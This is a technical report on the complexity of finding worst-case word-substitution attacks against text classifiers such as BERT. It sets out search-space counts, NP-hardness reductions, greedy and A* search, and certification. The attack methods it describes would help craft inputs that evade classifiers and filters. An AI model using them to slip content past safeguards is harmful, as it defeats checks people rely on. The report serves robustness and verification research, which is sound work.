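# Searching for the worst-case text substitution: computational hardness, greedy guarantees and the gap left by heuristic search

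## What is being searched, and how large is the space?

A word-substitution attack changes the output of a language-processing model by replacing some words in its input with others that a human reader would accept as equivalent. The usual target is a classifier, a model that assigns each text one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labelled it negative with 100% confidence after "perfect" was changed to "spotless".

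Researchers use such attacks to measure how robust a model is, but if the search misses the most damaging combination of words, the model looks more robust than it is. Finding that combination is a combinatorial optimisation problem, in which the attacker wants the best option from a finite list that is usually too long to check in full.

### From a sentence to an optimisation problem

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the choice with the sentence "I like to eat lunch in this cafe", in which six of the eight words have substitutes.

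| Index | 1st word | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | I | like | to | eat | lunch | in | this | cafe |
| 1 | – | fancy | – | have | food | from | the | restaurant |
| 2 | – | love | – | get | brunch | at | that | cafeteria |
| 3 | – | adore | – | – | – | – | – | eatery |

An attacker who picks "love", "have", "brunch" and "eatery" gets "I love to have brunch in this eatery". The list of indices (0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 3) describes this text completely.

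A position is a place in the text that holds one word, and n is the number of positions. A substitute is a word that may replace the original at a given position, and k is the number of substitutes per position, not counting the original. In the table k varies from 0 to 3, but in the formulas below it is the same at every position. The edit budget m is the largest number of positions the attacker may change. For the lunch sentence above, m must be at least 4. The same definitions apply to attacks that work on single characters or on tokens, the word pieces into which a model splits its input.

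The attacker also needs a score to maximise. Lei and colleagues use the probability that the classifier gives to a chosen wrong label. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses one minus the probability of the true label, so probability on any wrong label raises the score. The two scores are equal when there are only two labels. A query is one evaluation of the target model on one text.

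The formal problem then runs as follows. Given a text x, choose indices l₁, …, lₙ, each from {0, 1, …, k} and at most m of them different from zero, so that the altered text has the highest possible score:

maximise score(T_l(x)) subject to ‖l‖₀ ≤ m

Here T_l(x) is the text that the indices l produce from x, and ‖l‖₀ counts the non-zero indices. The text that solves this problem is the worst case. (Lei and colleagues count the original word among their k options, so their k − 1 is k here.)

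They also write the problem as a choice of positions. For a set S of positions, let f(S) be the highest score the attacker can reach by changing only positions in S. The task is to find the set of at most m positions with the largest f(S). This form is convenient for proofs, but it does not show that computing a single value of f may take up to (k+1)^|S| queries, where |S| is the number of positions in S.

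Most attacks in the literature do not search for the maximum. The searches that Yoo and colleagues compare stop as soon as the predicted label changes, and *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) defines the attacker's goal as any allowed text with a different label. With two labels, an attack succeeds once the wrong label's score passes one half, although another allowed version of the same sentence may raise it to 0.99. The difference matters little to an attacker who only wants to get one message past a filter, but it matters to someone who wants to certify the filter. One successful text proves that the model fails, whereas an unsuccessful search proves that the model is robust only if it has covered every allowed text. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a model as robust on an input only if it classifies even the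 worst allowed alteration correctly.

### Search space, search algorithm and budget

Morris and colleagues split an attack into a goal function, a transformation that generates changes, constraints that rule out some of them, and a search method. Yoo and colleagues regroup these parts to compare search methods. The transformation and constraints together define the search space, which is all the altered texts the attacker may use. The search algorithm determines which of those texts to try and in what order, and the query budget limits how many it may try.

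The choice of space can affect the success rate more than anything else. Yoo and colleagues used plain greedy search, which makes the best single change at each step, to attack the same BERT classifier on Yelp reviews in three different spaces, though the constraints also differed somewhat. The search succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews when the substitutes came from neighbouring word vectors, 63.2% when they were synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, and 93.2% when they came from another database, HowNet. A paper that introduces a new algorithm together with a looser space can therefore report a large gain that has little to do with the algorithm. Yoo and colleagues found that many earlier papers had changed both at once.

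*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) surveys the sources of substitute words. Synonym lists are simple but often ignore the sense in which a word is used. Word vectors place words from similar contexts close together, including antonyms such as "fast" and "slow"; a correction called counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart. A language model can propose words that fit the particular sentence, but this makes the attack slower, and the list of candidates changes with the context. Attackers then filter the candidates, for instance by requiring the same part of speech or a minimum similarity between the whole altered text and the original.

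Filters of this kind can make the space hard to define. In an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the allowed substitutes depended on the changes already made, so one replacement could permit or forbid another. Jia and colleagues instead fixed all substitutes relative to the original sentence and allowed one replacement per position. Repeated replacements quickly drift from the original meaning. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single class that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

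### Counting the texts

With fixed substitutes the count is elementary. Each position offers k + 1 options, the original word and its k substitutes, and the choices are independent. That makes (k+1)ⁿ texts, one of which is the original, so without an edit budget the attacker faces

(k+1)ⁿ − 1

altered texts, the figure that Yoo and colleagues also give. If k differs between positions, a product replaces the power. The lunch sentence has 4 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 3 · 4 = 1,296 versions, or 1,295 without the original.

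An edit budget calls for a sum. To change exactly i positions, the attacker first chooses which ones, in C(n, i) ways (the number of ways to pick i things out of n), and then one of k substitutes at each, in kⁱ ways. Adding up from one change to m gives

Σ C(n, i) · kⁱ, for i = 1, …, m.

A sentence of 20 words with 10 substitutes each has 11²⁰ − 1, or about 6.7 × 10²⁰, altered versions if there is no edit budget. With a budget of m = 4, the sum is 200 + 19,000 + 1,140,000 + 48,450,000 = 49,609,200. At a thousand queries a second, searching all of the smaller space takes about 14 hours, and searching all of the larger one takes about 21 billion years. Nearly 98% of the smaller space consists of texts with exactly four changes, so each further edit allowed adds far more texts than all the previous ones together. For a fixed m, the count grows only as a power of the length, roughly as (nk)^m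 / m!, but it becomes exponential when m grows with the text.

Published counts agree with the formula. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace each letter with one neighbouring key on the keyboard. The short review "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 letters, so the formula gives 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,951 variants with one to three typos, which matches their count. For the largest case in their collection of film-review sentences, they report 206, 21,116 and 1,436,026 texts with up to one, two and three typos. These match the sum for n = 205 and k = 1, plus one for the original. A fourth typo would bring the total to about 73 million, and Huang and colleagues stopped their exhaustive search on these sentences at three.

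Exhaustive search is infeasible for longer texts. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight substitutes per word in IMDB film reviews and counted a median of 10³¹ possible texts per review, with a maximum of 10²⁷¹. About 33 words with eight substitutes each are enough to reach the median.

The space is larger still when the attacker may write anything at all. These *free tokens* need not resemble any original, so each position can hold any entry in the vocabulary V, and a string of L tokens has |V|^L possible values (*A Bayesian approach for prompt optimization in pre-trained language models*, 2023). The language model RoBERTa-large has a vocabulary of 50,265 entries. Rounding that to 50,000 gives about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible strings of twenty free tokens, about 10⁷³ times as many as for the twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word.

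### Why a large space can still be easy to search

The worst case can be easy to find even in spaces this large. Suppose that each substitution changes the score by its own fixed amount, whatever else the attacker changes. For the twenty-word sentence, the attacker can then measure every gain with 201 queries, one for the original and one for each of the 200 single substitutions. Taking the best substitute at each position, and then applying up to four of these with the largest positive gains, yields the exact worst case among 49,609,200 texts. Without an edit budget, the same 201 queries are enough for the space of 6.7 × 10²⁰.

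Lei and colleagues prove that the problem has a fast exact solution if a first-order approximation replaces the classifier. This approximation is a straight-line estimate from the classifier's slope at the original text, so the contributions of the positions add up. A real classifier is not linear, so the solution of the simplified problem need not be the worst case of the original one.

The search is difficult because substitutions can interact. Suppose three substitutions at different positions raise the score by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 when made alone, and the edit budget is two. If gains add up, the best pair is the first two, with a gain of 0.35. But these two may remove the same piece of evidence, so that the second adds nothing to the first and their joint gain is only 0.20. The first and third, whose gains still add up to 0.25, are then the better pair. Single-word queries cannot reveal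 this overlap. Testing all pairs in the twenty-word sentence takes 19,000 further queries, and triples or quadruples may interact in ways that no pair shows.

In the extreme case, every text but one gets the same score. An attacker who can only query the model then has no score differences to guide the search and, in the worst case, must try every text. Ye and colleagues note that certifying robustness likewise requires examining every candidate unless more is known about the model's structure. Both the guarantees and the practical success of search methods therefore depend on some regularity in the score.

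### What the attacker can observe

An attacker's access to the model determines how much of that regularity they can use. The literature distinguishes three access settings, but the search space and its worst case are the same in all three.

With *gradient access*, also called the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute how the score responds to small shifts in the word vectors. One backward pass through the network gives an estimate of how every substitution would change the score. Roth and colleagues point out that the estimate assumes the score is nearly linear and treats each position as if the others stayed fixed. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, though attacks that use the estimate usually succeed anyway.

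With *scores only* (the soft-label setting), each query returns the model's output probabilities, so the attacker can measure the exact effect of a substitution with one query. The 201-query calculation above needs this kind of access.

With *labels only*, the hard-label setting, a query returns just the predicted label. Most substitutions do not change the label, so the attacker cannot tell a useless one from one that brought the text close to the decision boundary. Many hard-label attacks therefore replace words at random until the label flips, then work back towards the original text while keeping the wrong label. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) frame the aim of such an attack as a different optimisation problem: among the texts that the model misclassifies, find the one that is most fluent and most similar to the original, within a fixed number of queries.

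Guo and colleagues consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker sees only labels, since most commercial interfaces do not return probabilities. They also note that queries cost money and that sending many similar inputs can expose the attacker. Query budgets in this hard-label setting can be very small. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks at 100 queries per text, enough to test about one in half a million of the texts in the space of 49,609,200.

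### NP-hardness and approximation

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³. Exhaustive search over (k+1)ⁿ texts is not efficient by this definition. NP-hardness concerns whether a cleverer method could be.

The class NP contains the yes/no problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there an allowed text with a score of at least 0.9?" is in NP if the model runs in polynomial time, because one can check a candidate by counting its changes and running the model once. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A problem is NP-complete if it is both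 NP-hard and in NP.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study free tokens placed in front of a question to a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The loss is a number that falls as the desired answer becomes more probable. They show that deciding whether some prompt of limited length brings the loss down to a given value is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. Finding the prompt with the lowest loss is NP-hard, because comparing its loss with the given value would answer the yes/no question.

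Lei and colleagues prove that the substitution problem above is NP-hard for general classifiers by a reduction, which translates a known hard problem into this one. No fast method can therefore solve it for every model and every text, unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. The proof does not show that any particular sentence is hard to attack, and the additive score is still easy to maximise in a space of the same size.

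When the exact optimum is infeasible to find, an algorithm may still be guaranteed to come within some distance of it. An algorithm has approximation factor α if it reaches at least α times the optimal value on every instance the guarantee covers. Lei and colleagues obtain a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, for greedy search when the score is submodular, which roughly means that changes bring diminishing returns. If the worst case has a score of 0.90, greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 0.57, enough to flip the label when there are only two. If the worst case is 0.70, the guaranteed score is only 0.44, and the search may end without finding a successful text even though one exists. Many heuristics have no such guarantee. They may come very close to the worst case on ordinary sentences, but showing how close requires comparing their results with the true maximum or a proven upper limit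 on it.

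## When is finding the worst substitution NP-hard, and when is it easy?

Lei and colleagues prove that the general attack problem is NP-hard by starting from *subset sum*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given target. They convert each instance of subset sum into a text with substitutes and a score, so that the worst case reveals the answer. A fast method for finding worst cases would therefore also solve subset sum quickly.

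### The subset-sum reduction

For the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 11 and the target 15, the matching text has four words. The model represents each word by a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The first entries of the four words' vectors are 3, 5, 7 and 11, in that order, and all other entries are zero. Every word has one substitute, whose vector is all zeros, and the model adds up the vectors of the words in the text. Replacing a word removes its number from the sum, so the sixteen versions of the text correspond to the sixteen possible selections of numbers. Only 3 + 5 + 7 equals 15, so the attacker should replace just the fourth word.

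The score has to single out this text, but the formula in the paper's appendix does not, because it maximises the squared distance between the sum and the target. The sums range from 0 to 26, and the one farthest from 15 is 0, which the attacker reaches by replacing all four words. The farthest sum is also 0 for a target of 17, although no selection adds up to 17. With positive numbers, the farthest sum always lies at one end of the range, so this problem is trivial to solve, and solving it does not determine whether the target is reachable.

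The accompanying text describes the aim as finding the best approximation of the target, and that version works. The attacker maximises *minus* the squared distance between the sum and the target. For the target 15 the best value is 0, and for 17 it is −1, because the nearest sums are 16 and 18. A best value of 0 means some selection sums exactly to the target.

The repaired proof still shows that the problem is NP-hard, but it no longer supports the claim by Lei and colleagues that the problem is hard even for some convex classifiers. A convex function curves upwards, as x² does, whereas minus the squared distance curves downwards. No convex function of a single sum would work instead, because such a function is highest at one end of the sum's range, and the attacker can reach either end by treating each word separately.

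Another weakness is that subset sum is hard only when the numbers are very large. One can solve it by listing the sums reachable so far. The list starts as {0}. Including 3 extends it to {0, 3}, including 5 to {0, 3, 5, 8}, and including 7 to {0, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15}, which contains the target, 15. Sums above the target can be dropped, so the list never needs more than 16 entries, however many numbers there are. The work is therefore at most proportional to n times the target. Subset sum is thus only *weakly* NP-hard, the term for NP-hard problems that become easy in this way when their numbers are small.

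For a 100-word text with numbers of up to six digits, all sums stay below 100 million, and an ordinary computer can complete the list in minutes. Hard cases need numbers with roughly as many binary digits as the text has words, or about 30 decimal digits for 100 words, while standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven. The proof holds for "general classifiers" but leaves open whether the problem is still hard for word vectors of a realistic size.

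### A sturdier reduction from max-cut

The following reduction avoids both weaknesses. It is original to this report and not a published proof, though its ingredients are standard. It starts from *max-cut*, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible are "cut", meaning they run between the groups. Max-cut is NP-hard, and its input contains no large numbers.

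The text has one position for each vertex of the graph, and each position has one possible substitute. The original words all have the zero vector. Each vector has one entry per edge, and each edge has an arbitrarily chosen direction. In a substitute's vector, an edge's entry is +1 if the edge starts at the substitute's vertex, −1 if it ends there, and 0 otherwise. These vectors are the rows of the graph's signed incidence matrix. The score is the squared Euclidean length of the sum of all word vectors in the text.

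The entry for an edge is 0 if the attacker substitutes at neither end, and also 0 if the attacker substitutes at both, because +1 and −1 cancel. If the attacker substitutes at exactly one end, the entry is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. The score therefore counts the edges with exactly one substituted end, which is the size of the cut between the substituted and unsubstituted positions.

In a triangle with edges 1→2, 2→3 and 1→3, the three substitutes have the vectors (1, 0, 1), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, −1). The eight possible texts score as follows.

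| Substituted positions | Sum of the vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, −1, −1) | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, −1, 0) | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0, −1) | 2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

The worst case has a score of 2, which is also the largest number of edges one can cut in a triangle. On a large graph, the same construction turns any fast method for finding the worst text into a fast method for max-cut. The score is convex, the entries are only −1, 0 and 1, and k is 1. Dividing the score by the number of edges puts it between 0 and 1. Limiting edits to half the positions does not make the problem easier, because swapping the two groups leaves the cut unchanged, so the attacker can always substitute in the smaller group.

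However, the vectors need more entries as the graph grows. Some growth is unavoidable for a convex score of this kind. The Longest Vector Sum problem is to choose vectors so that their sum is as long as possible. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, treat it as a special case of a question about neural networks. When the vectors have a fixed number d of entries, searching the extreme points of all possible sums solves the problem in polynomial time, but the exponent grows in proportion to d. Lei and colleagues use word vectors with 300 entries. With an exponent near 300, this method would be much slower than trying all 2¹⁰⁰ versions of a 100-word text with one substitute per word.

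A very small neural network can compute the same cut. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, writes max-cut with two ReLU units per edge. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let xᵢ be 1 if the attacker substitutes at position i and 0 if not. Then

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

which is 1 exactly when the edge between i and j is cut. Six units in a single hidden layer are enough for the triangle. Soltanalian also cites a result of Håstad by which, beyond some constant factor, even approximating the largest cut is NP-hard. The same limit then applies to approximating the worst text.

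### Choosing substitutes instead of positions

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, describe the attack as a choice of substitutes, where Lei and colleagues choose positions. For "I love this movie", suppose that "like" and "favor" may replace "love", and that "film" and "picture" may replace "movie". The ground set V holds all four substitutes, and the attacker picks a subset S of it. The subset {like, film} gives "I like this film". The subset {like, favor} is not allowed, since both words would have to stand in the same place. If Bᵢ is the set of substitutes for position i, the problem is

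maximise f(S) over S ⊆ V, subject to |S ∩ Bᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i.

A word that can appear at two positions counts as two different elements, so the sets Bᵢ do not overlap. The constraint is a *partition matroid*. A matroid is a family of allowed sets with two properties: every subset of an allowed set is allowed, and if one allowed set is smaller than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one so that the result is still allowed. Because of the second property, an attacker who has made fewer substitutions than the maximum can always add another. In the example, nine of the sixteen subsets of V are allowed, which matches the formula (k+1)ⁿ for n = 2 positions with k = 2 substitutes each.

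Liu and colleagues set no overall edit budget, so an attacker who has one must also keep |S| ≤ m. In their formulation, one query gives the value of f(S), whereas computing one value of Lei and colleagues' function of positions may require searching many texts. However, f can decrease when substitutes are added to S, while the function of positions never decreases when positions are added, because the attacker may leave them unchanged. In the triangle, for example, substituting at all three positions brings the score back from 2 to 0.

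Liu and colleagues cite a proof of NP-hardness for a more general problem, which permits up to dᵢ elements from each Bᵢ. The attack is the special case in which every dᵢ is 1. A special case of a hard problem may be easy, as the additive score shows, so the cited proof does not establish that the attack problem is NP-hard. The max-cut reduction shows that it is NP-hard even with one substitute per position, when the constraint excludes no subset.

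### Hardness for ReLU networks

Research on verifying neural networks has produced similar results that don't involve text. Verification means deciding whether a network's output stays within given limits for *every* input in a region. The opposite question, called reachability, is whether *some* input in the region produces a particular kind of output, such as a wrong label.

Katz and colleagues (2017) argued that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks with two layers and any number of outputs. Weng and colleagues (2018) showed that a network with one output is hard to verify, and hard to approximate, if the number of layers is unlimited. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) summarise both results and strengthen them by showing that the problem is hard even with two layers and one output, for any input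 region that contains an open set, meaning one with some volume. They conclude that the hardness comes from the ReLU layer and not from a contrived region.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repairs gaps in the proofs by Katz and colleagues. To show that reachability is in NP, Katz and colleagues had used the input itself as the solution to check, but they did not rule out that its real numbers might need enormously many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead record which ReLU units are active. Once that is known, each unit either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear, and linear programming finds a suitable input in polynomial time if one exists. The argument also shows that reachability takes polynomial time when the number of ReLU units, r, is bounded, because there are at most 2^r patterns to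 try.

The hardness proof starts from *3SAT*, the problem of making a list of clauses true at once, each of the form "A or not B or C". The inputs of the network stand for the truth values, and must be 0 or 1 even though the network accepts any real number. The component that Katz and colleagues had designed to enforce this also let other values through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with

z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

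which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They then proved NP-hardness for two restricted kinds of network separately: those with one hidden layer and one output, and deeper ones with several outputs whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive). An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the hardness to networks in which every unit is a ReLU.

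Text avoids both difficulties. An altered text is a finite list of indices that anyone can check with one run of the model, and each position has only k + 1 options, so nothing has to force the inputs to be 0 or 1. To translate 3SAT into an attack, let the original word at a position mean "false" and its only substitute "true". The clause "A or not B or C" becomes the unit

ReLU(1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

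whose output is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The sum u of these units counts the false clauses. One more unit computes the score ReLU(1 − u), which is 1 if all clauses are true and 0 if any is false.

This score also rules out approximation. If a polynomial-time algorithm were guaranteed to reach even 1% of the optimal score on every model, it would find a text with a positive score on this network whenever one exists, and so would solve 3SAT. Froese and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with real inputs, approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Greedy search therefore cannot guarantee a factor of 1 − 1/e for classifiers in general, and any such guarantee must assume a property that excludes scores like this one.

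### Why certifying robustness is the coNP side

One successful text proves that a model fails, but a defender can't prove that no such text exists by presenting a single example. In the triangle, one text is enough to prove that a score of 2 is possible. Proving that 3 is impossible requires either checking all eight texts or giving an argument that covers them, for example that two of the three vertices always end up in the same group, which leaves the edge between them uncut. A large graph without helpful structure may have no such short argument.

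In NP, "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs; in *coNP*, "no" answers do. "Does a successful attack exist?" is in NP, and "Is the model robust on this text?" is in coNP, because a successful attack proves that the answer is no. A problem is coNP-complete if its complement, the same question with the yes and no answers swapped, is NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that verification is coNP-complete even for ReLU networks only four units wide, and notes that complete verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN answer this question. A complete verifier always ends with either a proof of robustness or a counterexample.

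An algorithm that finds the exact worst case settles both questions, so neither side has an advantage in running time. But most computer scientists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, some robust models have no short proof of robustness. In practice, defenders often settle for an upper bound on the score that is quick to compute but may be too high, such as the interval bounds of Huang and colleagues. If this bound is below the decision threshold, the model is robust. Otherwise, the question remains open.

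### A limit that needs no complexity assumption

All the results so far depend on the unproven assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. A much simpler argument, which doesn't need this assumption, limits an attacker who can only query the model. Suppose one of N texts is adversarial, each is equally likely to be the one, and all the others receive the same score. Then q queries find the adversarial text with probability at most q/N.

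To see why, consider an attacker with a fixed strategy. Every answer is the same until the search succeeds, so the strategy amounts to a list of q texts chosen in advance. The hidden text is on that list with probability at most q/N. An attacker who makes random choices in effect draws one such list at random, so the same bound holds on average over the lists. Neither argument limits the attacker's computing power, so the bound holds even if that power is unlimited.

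If one of the 48,450,000 versions of the twenty-word sentence with exactly four changes is adversarial, it takes about 24 million queries to have a 50% chance of finding it.

A single ReLU unit can create this situation. Let xₐ, x_b, x_c and x_d be 1 when four particular substitutes are present, and let the score be

ReLU(xₐ + x_b + x_c + x_d − 3).

With an edit budget of four, exactly one text scores 1 and all others score 0, but an attacker who can read the weights sees immediately which four substitutes to choose. The q/N bound comes from missing information, whereas NP-hardness remains even when the attacker knows every weight. In real classifiers, partial changes usually do move the score, which is why query attacks work, so the bound does not apply to these classifiers as it stands.

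### Additive scores

The easiest case is the additive score. The first-order Taylor approximation that Lei and colleagues solve exactly is additive, and it assumes a smooth classifier. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the score with respect to the word vector at position i, computed at the original text. A substitute with vector v changes the approximate score by the inner product of gᵢ with the difference between v and the original word's vector, regardless of which words are replaced at other positions. These nk inner products replace the single-word queries of the earlier calculation, and the rest of the selection is the same.

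The gain has to be measured against the original word. The published proof instead assigns each position the value of its best option and leaves out what the unchanged positions contribute. Suppose the original word contributes 5 at position A and its best substitute contributes 6, while at position B the original contributes 0 and the best substitute 3. If only one change is allowed, ranking by the substitute's value selects A, for a total of 6, while ranking by gain selects B, for a total of 8.

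An exact solution to the simplified problem can still be a weak attack. Lei and colleagues point out that ReLU units are not smooth and that synonyms may have quite different vectors, so a linear estimate made at the original text can be far off. They tested attacks on a convolutional classifier (a network that applies the same filters to every short stretch of text), allowing changes to 20% of the words. The gradient method succeeded on 12.8% of news articles, 3.4% of emails and 9.1% of Yelp reviews. Greedy search, which measured the actual score of each substitution, succeeded on 28.4%, 24.9% and 45.0%. The max-cut score is an extreme example because its gradient at the original text is zero, so the linear estimate of every substitution's effect is also zero, although each substitution that touches an edge raises the true score.

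### Scores that add up over short windows

The search can be easy even when words interact. If the score is a sum of terms that each depend on a short window of neighbouring words, *dynamic programming* finds the exact worst case. It works through the text from left to right and keeps only the partial solutions that could still be best.

In a small example, three words have one substitute each, and the score is the sum of a term that depends on words 1 and 2 and a term that depends on words 2 and 3.

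| Choice within the pair | Term for words 1–2 | Term for words 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| keep both | 0 | 0 |
| replace only the left word | 2 | 1 |
| replace only the right word | 1 | 1 |
| replace both | 0 | 4 |

If word 2 stays, the attacker does best by replacing word 1, which gives 2. If word 2 is replaced, the attacker does best by keeping word 1, which gives 1. The other two beginnings can be dropped, because word 1 doesn't affect the rest of the score once the choice at word 2 is fixed. Adding word 3 gives at most 2 + 1 = 3 if word 2 stays and 1 + 4 = 5 if it is replaced. The worst case therefore keeps word 1, replaces words 2 and 3, and scores 5.

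For windows of h words, the attacker must remember the last h − 1 choices and the number of changes made so far, and try k + 1 options at each new position. This takes about

n · (m+1) · (k+1)^h

steps. For the twenty-word sentence with ten substitutes per word and a budget of four, windows of three words take about 133,000 steps, against 49.6 million texts for exhaustive search. Windows of five words take 16 million, and windows of six take 177 million, more than checking every text. Without an edit budget the factor m + 1 disappears, and three-word windows need about 27,000 steps to search a space of 6.7 × 10²⁰ texts. The attacker does need the value of each window's term, which usually means access to the model's parameters.

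Linear classifiers over short word sequences have such a score, and so does a convolutional classifier that averages its filter outputs and then applies a linear layer. With two labels, the final conversion into a probability does not matter, because it preserves the order of the scores. Many convolutional text classifiers, including those of Lei and colleagues, instead keep only each filter's largest output over the whole text. The effect of changing one window can then depend on distant windows, and the search can encode maximum coverage, another NP-hard problem. Max-cut is difficult for dynamic programming for a similar reason. An edge may join the first word to the last, and only a window spanning the entire text covers that edge.

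### Graph search with A*

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses a method that works for any classifier in principle but is fast only for some. The method represents the possible alterations as a graph in which each node is an altered input and each edge is a single change with a cost. The attacker wants the lowest-cost path from the original to an input that the model misclassifies with a chosen level of confidence.

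The search algorithm, *A\**, scores each node by adding the cost of reaching it from the original to an estimate of the remaining cost of reaching a successful input. It always expands the node with the lowest score by generating every input one change away. If the estimate is *admissible*, meaning it never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first successful input that A\* selects for expansion is a lowest-cost one. Any lower-cost solution would still have a node on its path in the queue with a lower score, and A\* would have selected that node earlier. An estimate of zero everywhere is admissible and turns A\* into uniform-cost search, which explores all inputs in order of cost.

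A\* searches for the successful text with the lowest total edit weight, but it can also be used to find the highest score within an edit budget of m substitutions. If every substitution has weight 1, this lowest total is the minimum number of substitutions needed for success, and a successful text exists within the budget exactly when that number is at most m. An attacker can therefore approach the worst-case score by repeating the search with higher confidence levels until the minimum exceeds m. Because finding the worst-case score is NP-hard, on some models either the search or the computation of a good estimate must take very long.

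For a linear model, the estimate is the remaining change needed in the output divided by the largest absolute weight, which is the most that one unit of feature change can move the output. If the output must rise by 3 and the largest absolute weight is 0.5, the features must change by at least 6 units in total. In the main experiment, each step switches one feature off and another on, a change of 2 units, so at least three steps remain.

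Kulynych and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that detects automated Twitter accounts from features such as account age and number of replies, not from text. They attacked the 41 test accounts it had labelled as bots. Flipping the label took 2.2 changes on average, and reaching 75% confidence in the wrong label took 3.9. A\* expanded up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search, but in some cases A\* still took longer, which they attribute to their Python implementation. Multiplying the estimate by a factor ε greater than 1 makes the search faster and guarantees a solution whose cost is at most ε times the minimum. With ε = 5, the running time fell by three orders of magnitude, and every solution that only had to flip the label still had the minimum cost.

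These results do not show that A\* overcomes NP-hardness. The model was linear and the cost was a small whole number of steps, so a table of the best output reachable at each total cost would have solved the same problem in polynomial time. A\* is more useful when costs are irregular, such as the dollar prices of purchased tweets and likes that Kulynych and colleagues also consider. For a non-linear model, an admissible estimate requires a proven lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, and finding that bound is itself a verification problem. When Kulynych and colleagues replaced the bound with a first-order approximation for one non-linear classifier, the search again found only minimum-cost solutions, but this was no longer guaranteed because the approximation can overestimate the distance.

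### Small edit budgets and typical texts

Exhaustive search takes polynomial time when m is fixed, so NP-hardness concerns edit budgets that may grow with the text. With two changes allowed, the twenty-word sentence has 19,200 altered versions, which take about 19 seconds to check at a thousand queries a second. But the degree of the polynomial grows with m, so exhaustive search can be impractical even when m is fixed. A 200-word review with ten substitutes per word and four changes has about 6.5 × 10¹¹ versions, which would take about 20 years to check at the same rate.

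Even with full knowledge of the model, the worst-case running time still has m in the exponent. Let the positions again stand for the vertices of a graph, with one substitute each, and let the score count the edges with *both* ends substituted. A text with m changes reaches the score m(m − 1)/2 only if the m changed vertices form a clique, meaning that they are all joined to one another. All known algorithms for finding a clique of m vertices take time that grows as n to a power proportional to m. A substantially faster algorithm would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the widely held conjecture that 3SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. Froese and colleagues use a version of the clique problem to prove a similar result for ReLU networks with few inputs. Under the same hypothesis, essentially no algorithm is faster than enumerating all the regions in which the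 network is linear.

All of these reductions involve constructing both the model and the text. The network that counts cut edges was not trained, and its hardness does not imply that the problem is hard for a sentiment classifier that people use. NP-hardness would hold even if only a tiny share of model-text combinations were difficult. In the Twitter experiment, a hill-climbing search, which keeps only the best candidate at each step, found an optimal solution for every account when it only had to flip the label.

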